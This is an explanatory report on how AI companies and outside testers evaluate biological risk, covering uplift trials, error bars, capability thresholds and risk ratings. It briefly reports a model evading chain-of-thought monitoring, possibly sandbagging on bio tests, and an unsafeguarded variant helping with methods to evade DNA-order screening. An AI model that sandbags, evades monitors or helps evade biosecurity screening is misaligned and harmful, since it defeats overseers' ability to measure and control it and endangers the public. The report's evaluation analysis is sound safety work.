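The trial was too imprecise to show whether the models helped, but it measured the absolute success rate fairly well, and precisely enough to correct a forecast. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 77 is 2% to 13%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the success rate, and their median prediction was 27%. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a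 large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports both the lack of a statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure and the positive trend in the individual steps.

### Larger effects on screen and the dispute over why

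Studies of written and computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites the study's main result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, which means many of the answers were not independent. Another 47 people did the coding and agent tasks, usually one task each.

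One explanation for the gap between on-screen and laboratory results is that the hard part of laboratory work is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) that bad advice from the models explains part of the result. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task, one of the three core tasks.

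In the model group, 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 41% at the hands-on stage. The rate had initially appeared to be 21%, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle, because 56 people were counted in the original data as having chosen the right materials. The notebooks showed that many of those 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones.

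With only 29 people, the 95% interval for the new figure is 26% to 59%. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. The distinction between wrong advice and poor manual skill still matters for predicting what newer models can do, because a better model can correct wrong advice more easily than it can supply manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so the Active Site result is weak evidence about current models.

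Participants may also have done worse because of how they used the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although images can help a model diagnose problems. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped much. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, says it is not yet known whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

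METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and notes that AI companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, too little time for an eight-week trial. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies apply to each model in between. This would work only for releases that a company can partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards when a trial finds more uplift than expected.

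## What do model reports say about uncertainty, and what do they omit?

Large human trials take too long for most release decisions, so model reports mostly describe quicker tests, such as question sets and agent tasks. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how three companies reported such tests for chemical and biological risks. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were published between April and June 2025 and were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to assess, so the comparison probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it was.

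### Three reports from spring 2025

For most tests, two of the three researchers separately checked the report against the standard that McCaslin and colleagues had proposed, and marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, and invited the companies to object before finalising the results. All three had helped to write the standard. It came out after the reports, so the companies could not have used it as a guide.

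Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully, when each criterion is scored by its best treatment in any test. (The checklist has 28 entries, but some are alternatives, such as separate questions about human and automated graders.) No single test met all 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions. Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-reported test, and Google met 5 of 19 for its best.

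On the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human expert scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Readers need both to judge whether a model outperforms experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven, though, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model.

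None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full description of elicitation and no concrete account of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The missing elicitation details matter most for a claim that a model is safe, because a reader who doesn't know the setup can't judge how much a better one might improve the model's performance.

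Companies may have reasons for these omissions. Details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors, and published questions can end up in later models' training data. Like McCaslin and colleagues, Reed and colleagues recommend that a company show an independent organisation whatever it can't publish. They also think a single example question poses little risk if the company removes the sensitive parts, as OpenAI did when it published its 2024 trial of GPT-4.

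A private test in the Claude 4 report has 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of making them. That number is enough to calculate a standard error. But without an example question, readers can't tell whether the questions test recall of facts or planning and problem-solving, which would have very different implications for risk.

A checklist is an imperfect measure of openness. Because every criterion counts equally, a company could raise its total by naming the model that graded the answers while still leaving out the interval. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently, and that three reports from one season may not represent later practice. They also left out uplift trials and expert red-teaming, which the standard does not cover.

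### Tied scores and a change of format

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, later tested both models in its recommended format, in which they must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

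Random guesses are less likely to succeed in the second format. On a question with five options, a random guess at a single answer is right 20% of the time, compared with only 3% for a random guess among the 31 possible combinations. The second format also magnifies small differences in knowledge. Suppose a model judges each of five statements independently and is right about each with probability q. It then gets the whole question right with probability q⁵, which is 44% if q is 85% and 35% if q is 81%. In this simplified case, a 4-point difference in accuracy on single statements produces the 9-point difference in the scores.

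Neither format therefore gives the single true size of the improvement. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that scores stop rising even as models improve. The 9-point gap is also unlikely to be due to chance alone. On a test of 300 independent questions, the 95% interval for such a gap would run from about 1 to 17 points, and a question-by-question comparison would usually narrow it.

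Readers needed to know that another format existed and might separate the models. A confidence interval around each 59% would not have shown this, and more runs would have confirmed the tie because they would have repeated the same easy format. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, but it could not have warned readers that it was departing from SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published that only after the o3 report. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may account for some of the change.

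In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained that it had converted another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI now appears to use harder formats for both tests. The contents list of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, includes "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" and an open-ended ProtocolQA.

### What newer reports disclose

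OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the decision they inform. Some bear on the company's High threshold, some on its Critical threshold, and others are "informational". This grouping helps readers see which results could have changed a decision. It also means that a poor or surprising result on an informational test may have no stated consequence.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test. The laboratory test by Sequitur Research, an outside group, measures how much of a multi-week project the model can carry out in simulation without human steering after the start.

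The table lists only tests with a published size, number of repetitions or interval, so it favors better-documented tests and is not a fair sample of all company testing. The Google entry dates from late 2025 and the rest from 2026.

| Test | Tester and model | Items and runs | How the result is given | Condition or limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | At least ten passes through the full set | A score for each of four variants, with no interval in the caption | Refused questions are excluded |
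| Virology Capabilities Test | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Multiple choice, some questions with images | A mean with a bootstrap interval | Drawing out a model's best scientific help is error-prone |
| Long virology tasks | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Two tasks | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87, with no interval in the caption | Scores above 0.80 are notable |
| DNA-fragment design | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten pathogens | Full success on one pathogen, in one attempt | High-scoring designs may not work biologically |
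| Bio-Probe | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 21 results from seven academics | The model's probability that an experiment supports a hypothesis | Exploratory |
| Simulated laboratory work | Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra | Three harmless organisms | How much of the workflow the model completes alone | No threshold for concern yet |
| Simulated cyberattacks | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 13 challenges, 10 to 200 attempts at each | None solved | Results are preliminary |

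Several of these tests are so small that their size is more informative than their scores. Suppose a model in a test like Bio-Probe predicted 14 of 21 results correctly, or 67%. The Wilson interval would run from 45% to 83%, which includes the 50% expected from coin-tossing. The true uncertainty would probably be larger, because seven academics supplied the 21 results, and results from the same laboratory are likely to be related. A company can reasonably use such a test to explore a new question, but it would be weak evidence that a model had or lacked scientific judgement.

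The conditions of a test can matter as much as its size. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would reveal dangerous ideas. It told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. Turner quotes their finding that the model "shows weakness" and struggles to combine known concepts into new threats. This is evidence about what an untrained attacker might stumble on, but much weaker evidence about what an expert could get by giving the model detailed guidance. OpenAI disclosed enough about the prompts for readers to notice this limit, though the two experts withheld their specific findings for security reasons.

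OpenAI's wording about elicitation has also changed. In the o3 report, OpenAI described evaluations as a lower bound on what a model might be able to do. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". The earlier wording is safer, because someone with a better scaffold or more attempts might exceed the measured score. A charitable reading of the later wording is that no other reasoning setting available to users should do better, but a reader who took "upper bound" literally would think the elicitation gap was zero.

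The GPT-6 Astra card has good examples of labelled uncertainty, though they concern safeguards. For a test of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI gave labelled 95% confidence intervals. It also explained that half of the prompts were written by a system it had not used in training, which makes the result better evidence about new attacks. For another test, it plotted how often the model withstood every attack as the attacker made more attempts. The plot shows how a rare failure becomes more likely with repeated attempts, which an average failure rate would not show.

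OpenAI was less even-handed in summarizing a test with harmful images and text. It wrote that Astra had generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. It mentioned significance only for the decline, so readers can't tell from the written summary whether chance could also explain the improvements.

An interval on the latest score doesn't capture all the uncertainty in comparing models. In the same card, OpenAI warned that scores for older models might come from later versions of those models. It also warned that readers should generally not compare its new figures with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and questions had changed. Someone who assembled a trend from several years of reports could mistake the effect of a new grader for a new ability.

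Companies sometimes rely on such comparisons. Anthropic wrote in the opening summary of its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake in assessing the first model then carries over to the second. Small gains can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a test can't detect differences below 5 points, and a company releases four models in turn, each 3 points better than the last. The company could find no significant gain at any step and miss a total rise of 9 points. Comparing each new model with the first would reveal the rise.

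The age of a test can also affect what its score means, because a test that once distinguished between models may stop doing so. In its outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk judgement for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR looked at when Anthropic introduced its tests for the higher of its two biological thresholds. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of was the RNA design task, which first appeared in the Claude Opus 4.8 card of 28 May 2026.

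### OpenAI's results beside SecureBio's

Readers can check part of OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra against a separate assessment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High biological threshold and slightly better overall on those for the Critical threshold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability.

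SecureBio tested several variants built on the same trained model with different safeguards. One had no biological classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. A "railfree" variant also lacked the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. Others had the full safeguards of the released product. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, but SecureBio decided how to run the tests.

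SecureBio ran the Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times on each of four variants, which scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The first variant without classifiers scored about 61% on both this test and a newer version that is harder to pass through shortcuts. These scores were roughly 3 points above GPT-6 Astra's.

That gain is about as large as the spread among the four variants, which all share the same underlying model. The spread could have come from randomness in the answers, the safeguards, or the set of questions each variant refused, and any of these might also explain part of the apparent gain over GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio was therefore right to be modest about the gain, particularly since the new model scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, about 3 points below its predecessor's 72.8%.

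Ten repetitions are not enough to show whether the 3-point gain is likely to hold on a new set of questions. On a test of 300 questions, a score of 61% from a single pass has a standard error of 2.8 points, and repetition can't reduce the part of that error that comes from the choice of questions. Comparing the two models question by question would give a clearer answer.

The scores leave out any question that a variant refused to answer. SecureBio makes this correction because it wants to measure knowledge, and it explains that the results do not describe the help available to users of the safeguarded product. The correction works well if refusals are rare. If they are common, the remaining questions may be unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right. If it had answered everything, its score could have been anywhere from

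a(1 − r) to a(1 − r) + r.

If a model refuses 35% of the questions on a test and gets 60% of the others right, its score on the full test could be anywhere from 39% to 74%. If it refuses 90%, the range is 6% to 96%. These extremes are unlikely, but refusals can still make scores hard to compare. In an earlier assessment of a new model, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests and scored higher than the new model on the rest. They may have known more, or the questions they answered may have been easier. A report should give the refusal rate next to the corrected score, so that readers can tell how much the correction might matter.

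SecureBio received access on 26 October, and the configuration changed during testing. Its most consequential finding was that the first variant without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening, while earlier unreleased OpenAI models had refused all of them. In some cases, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion method, which a user could have applied to the original sequence.

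SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in the same test, even with the classifiers off. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

A single refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" would therefore have been misleading. The 2.1% and 100% figures are both correct, but they describe different versions, and an average would describe neither. SecureBio charted them separately and explained what had changed between the versions, which also let readers see that outside testing had led to a fix. Under its published principles, SecureBio discloses which configurations it could use for each evaluation and says publicly if its access was too limited for an adequate assessment.

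In one of its agent tests, SecureBio asked a model to rebuild published biological AI tools and reported a range across tasks of 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance. The range shows that the model beat the original on some tasks and fell well short on others, which an average would have hidden. But the range is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't show how much the result on any one task would change if the model tried again.

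An outside tester can also apply one procedure to models from different companies. The GPT-6.2 Astra variants and Claude Opus 5.5 are both near the top of SecureBio's chart. Readers could not safely make that comparison from the companies' own reports. For example, Anthropic's score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 is close to SecureBio's score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the two testers may have used different questions, prompts and rules for refusals.

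Agreement between SecureBio and OpenAI makes a simple mistake by either one less likely, but it offers less protection against an error that affects both. According to the safety overview that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have held back on the biological tests. A slightly lower score could result from chance, lower capability or less effort, and a confidence interval would account only for chance.

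SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the launch. Until then, anyone without access to SecureBio's unpublished report had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the model's biological tests.

### What error bars in company charts show

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that the error bars in AI companies' charts usually make results look more certain than they are. When companies draw error bars at all, most extend one standard error either side of the score. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to assume it almost certainly does. A 95% interval is about twice as wide.

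The difference could change whether a model appears to be safely below a safety threshold. For the invented model that got 23 of 33 questions right, a one-standard-error bar runs from 62% to 78%, entirely below the 80% threshold, but the 95% interval from the same data crosses it.

One-standard-error bars are also misleading in comparisons between models. Suppose two scores have independent errors and equal standard errors, and their bars just touch. The scores are then two standard errors apart, but the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of each score, so the gap is only about 1.4 of its own standard errors. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touched instead, a gap at least that large would occur about 0.6% of the time.

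Many error bars have no clear label. Arawjo gives the example of Scale AI, which follows its average scores with a plus-or-minus figure that its full leaderboard calls only a "range". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. Anthropic has described some of its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems" without saying whether they show a standard error or an interval. The phrase suggests the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

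Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, METR's work on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR labelled the bars clearly but drew them so faintly that they are hard to see.

Arawjo was describing recent charts, many of them from social media, not a systematic sample. Most showed general performance, and practice in reports on dangerous capabilities may differ. Companies can label their uncertainty properly, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for its jailbreak tests. Academic researchers often do no better than companies. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks used any statistical test, so a company that prints even a one-standard-error bar gives more information about uncertainty than many of those papers do.

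Switching to 95% intervals would not remove every misreading, because many people treat every value inside an error bar as possible and every value outside it as impossible. Arawjo recommends bars that fade gradually beyond the 95% interval, because faded plots led people to more accurate conclusions in experiments by the visualisation researchers Correll and Gleicher.

Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the gap between the scores is statistically significant, and the evidence for a gap may be stronger still if both models answered the same questions. Yet people tend to assume that overlapping intervals mean no real difference. Arawjo considers this caution reasonable for AI tests in general, because benchmarks measure real ability imperfectly. When the test is for a dangerous capability, however, it could lead a reader to dismiss a real increase as noise.

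## How do capability thresholds turn uncertain evidence into a yes or no?

A company has to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, however wide the interval around its score. Safety frameworks link that decision to capability thresholds, so someone has to declare the model above or below each one. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people make this judgement after reading the evidence, and no single test score determines it.

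### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts write a risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision and report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

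Anthropic does not name the deciding tests in advance, saying it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about them. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely.

The threshold for automated AI research does contain numbers. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If progress normally increases effective computing power ninefold each year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold. No test measures these quantities directly. Anthropic would have to estimate the normal rate, observe or forecast the new one, and judge how much of the difference came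 from automation rather than from extra staff or hardware.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed beforehand that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold too. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment" that accounts for how sound the tests were. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

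A test score can only be a proxy for what OpenAI's capability thresholds describe. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Someone has to judge whether a result on a programming test implies an effect that large.

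Google's decision on Gemini 3 Pro, described earlier, followed a similar sequence, from an early-warning threshold to harder tests and a review by experts.

An early-warning threshold acts as a safety margin by prompting action before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's original policy also had a margin, a "6x scaling buffer" based on how much a model grows in training. In a review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on what a model can do and says that its assessments include this uncertainty, but it does not quantify it. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI suggests either overcoming the problem with better elicitation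 or using a "conservative upper bound" on the model's score.

### Three rules applied to one result

The invented model from earlier answers 23 of 33 virology questions correctly, and the policy requires stronger safeguards at 80%. The company could act on the score, act on the upper end of the interval, or weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. The table compares these rules for this test and for one ten times as long with the same percentage of correct answers.

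| Rule | 23 of 33 correct | 230 of 330 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the score | 70%, so no new safeguards | 70%, so no new safeguards |
| Act on the upper bound | Interval reaches 83%, so add safeguards | Interval reaches 74%, so no new safeguards |
| Weigh the costs | Add safeguards if missing a dangerous model is more than about 15 times as costly as adding them needlessly | Add safeguards only if missing a dangerous model is more than 200,000 times as costly |

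A company that acts on the score will often miss a model whose true rate is just above the threshold. On the 33-question test, a model with a true rate of 85% would score below 80% more than one time in five. The company also has little reason to pay for a longer test, because that would make such a model less likely to score below the threshold by luck.

Acting on the upper bound of the confidence interval gives the company an incentive to measure more precisely, because a precise result may let it avoid safeguards that a vague one would require. But the company can narrow the interval by adding questions, without fixing a weak prompt or raising a small token budget. The rule also treats every threshold alike, whether a mistake would lead to a few wrongly refused questions or many deaths.

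To weigh the costs, the company needs P, the probability that the model is really above the threshold. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of adding safeguards to a harmless one. Adding safeguards is better on average when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means when

P > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards when P, the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold, is more than 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%. For 23 correct answers out of 33, P is about 6% if every true rate was equally likely before the test, so the company would add safeguards with the 1% cut-off but not with the 9% one.

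That 6% accounts only for chance variation in the test results. If an attacker's better setup would add 10 points to the model's score, a true rate of 70% in the company's setup would be enough to reach the threshold, and P would rise to about 45%. Adding safeguards would then be worthwhile even if a miss were only slightly worse than a false alarm.

The company usually doesn't know the size of the elicitation gap, so it may have no good way to choose between 6% and 45%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side. Three other sides might also have stars, but nobody has checked. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET recommends methods that report both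 numbers, which it calls belief and plausibility, because a single probability would hide the difference.

A range can be enough to make a decision. If the company in the example thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, its cut-off is just under 5%, and it should add safeguards whether P is 6% or 45%. If it thinks a miss is only 5 times as bad, its cut-off is about 17%, and it needs to learn more about the elicitation gap before it decides.

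### Two decisions to add safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic used something close to the upper-bound rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that year set out a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one, then a decision about the model's capability. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it had not determined that the model was above the threshold for helping people make known weapons. But it could no longer rule this out, partly because of the uplift trial described earlier, so it applied its ASL-3 protections, a set of measures against misuse and theft of the model.

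OpenAI made a similar decision that summer about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions were also sensible under the rule of weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a miss. Both companies could still launch their products, so a false alarm would mainly have meant some wrongly blocked requests and extra security work, while a miss could have contributed to a mass-casualty attack. Even a small probability of that harm justifies the safeguards.

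Doubt about a higher threshold can disrupt a company's work much more. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it would halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company that applied the upper-bound rule to this threshold would have to halt development whenever it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2026. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

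### Anthropic's move away from ruling capabilities out

A company that promises to rule out a capability needs tests that the model still fails. Once the model passes them all, the company can no longer rule the capability out, but it may still have little evidence that the model is dangerous, because the tests were easier than the real threat. If the rule is that a model counts as above the threshold unless the capability has been ruled out, every later model would then count as above it.

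In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar document, so Anthropic did much of the extra work without having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

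Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry standard alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

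Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the risk chapter in that model's system card, describes less emphasis on binary "rule-in/rule-out" thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes a risk report covering all its main models every three to six months. Between reports, it discusses how a significantly more capable model changes its assessment of the risks.

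A developer's overall judgement can be stricter than its thresholds. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's cyber capabilities. The outside summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* reports that nothing in Anthropic's policy required this.

A company can also set aside a high score. In an Anthropic test, a variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. A company that acted on either the score or its upper bound would have declared the threshold crossed. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons for doubt, since simulated people may be much easier to persuade than real ones. But if high scores don't count, the test can only provide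 evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed, and Anthropic would need a different test to show that it has.

### The verdict on novel weapons

The hardest decisions concern CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological and chemical weapons. The model would fill the role of a specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic compares the model's effect with a world that has only the AI models of 2023.

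No company can safely test this directly. Anthropic has to infer it from easier tasks and from experts' opinions of the model's scientific judgement.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold. In the system card, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The conclusion is compatible with that uplift, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist the team lacks. But the verdict then depends heavily on how Anthropic words the threshold.

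Anthropic had revised that wording on 26 May 2026, a few weeks before it assessed Mythos 5. It said the change would make the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new version leaves out other ways a model could help. For example, a model that let a team test many more designs, but never did the work of a world-leading specialist, could increase the danger and stay below the threshold.

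For the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same verdict with "some uncertainty". After reviewing the public evidence, MCNAIR agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but it had several criticisms of the evidence. The verdict depended mostly on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The model may also have had too small a token budget on the RNA design task. It had a million tokens, worth about $50, while the people it competed with had two to three hours each. MCNAIR estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

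That comparison is rough, because an hour of expert time and a million tokens are not interchangeable. But the score was below its maximum, so a larger budget might have raised it. MCNAIR suggests that Anthropic plot the score against the budget, as AISI recommends for cyber tests.

MCNAIR was also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical capabilities, although METR had tested the model's capacity for AI research. MCNAIR worked only from what Anthropic had published, so its agreement helps check the reasoning but not the results.

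A "yes" verdict would have changed little for most users. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It had already done much of this when it launched Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, because it initially blocked almost all biology queries.

It would have mattered more for the security of the model itself. Anthropic recommends that a developer with a CB-2 model protect it against theft by well-resourced attackers, probably at about level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. However, its policy requires it to discuss in its risk reports whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standard.

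### Likelihood words in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. It covers the company's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. For the most serious harms, Anthropic mostly states its conclusions in words such as "low" and "unlikely".

The rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting, had been changing for months. In February, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". For Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, the rating rose to "low". Anthropic believed that the risk had grown between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but anyone who recorded only the category "very low" would have missed the change.

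The August rating is the conclusion of a long argument. Anthropic divides misalignment into what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

The table lists the main claims in that argument, as Mowshowitz quotes them.

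| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's term |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities, such as hiding their reasoning | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence |
| People or monitoring systems mitigate the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
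| They mitigate the harm from pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

The formula multiplies numbers, so the result depends on which numbers the words represent. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, "very unlikely" covers any probability up to 10%. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a probability of 10% and people would prevent 60% of the harm. The remaining risk would be equivalent to a 4% chance of the full harm. If the probability were 0.1%, the remaining risk would be equivalent to a 0.04% chance. Both starting probabilities count as "very unlikely", but many people would accept the smaller risk and reject the larger one.

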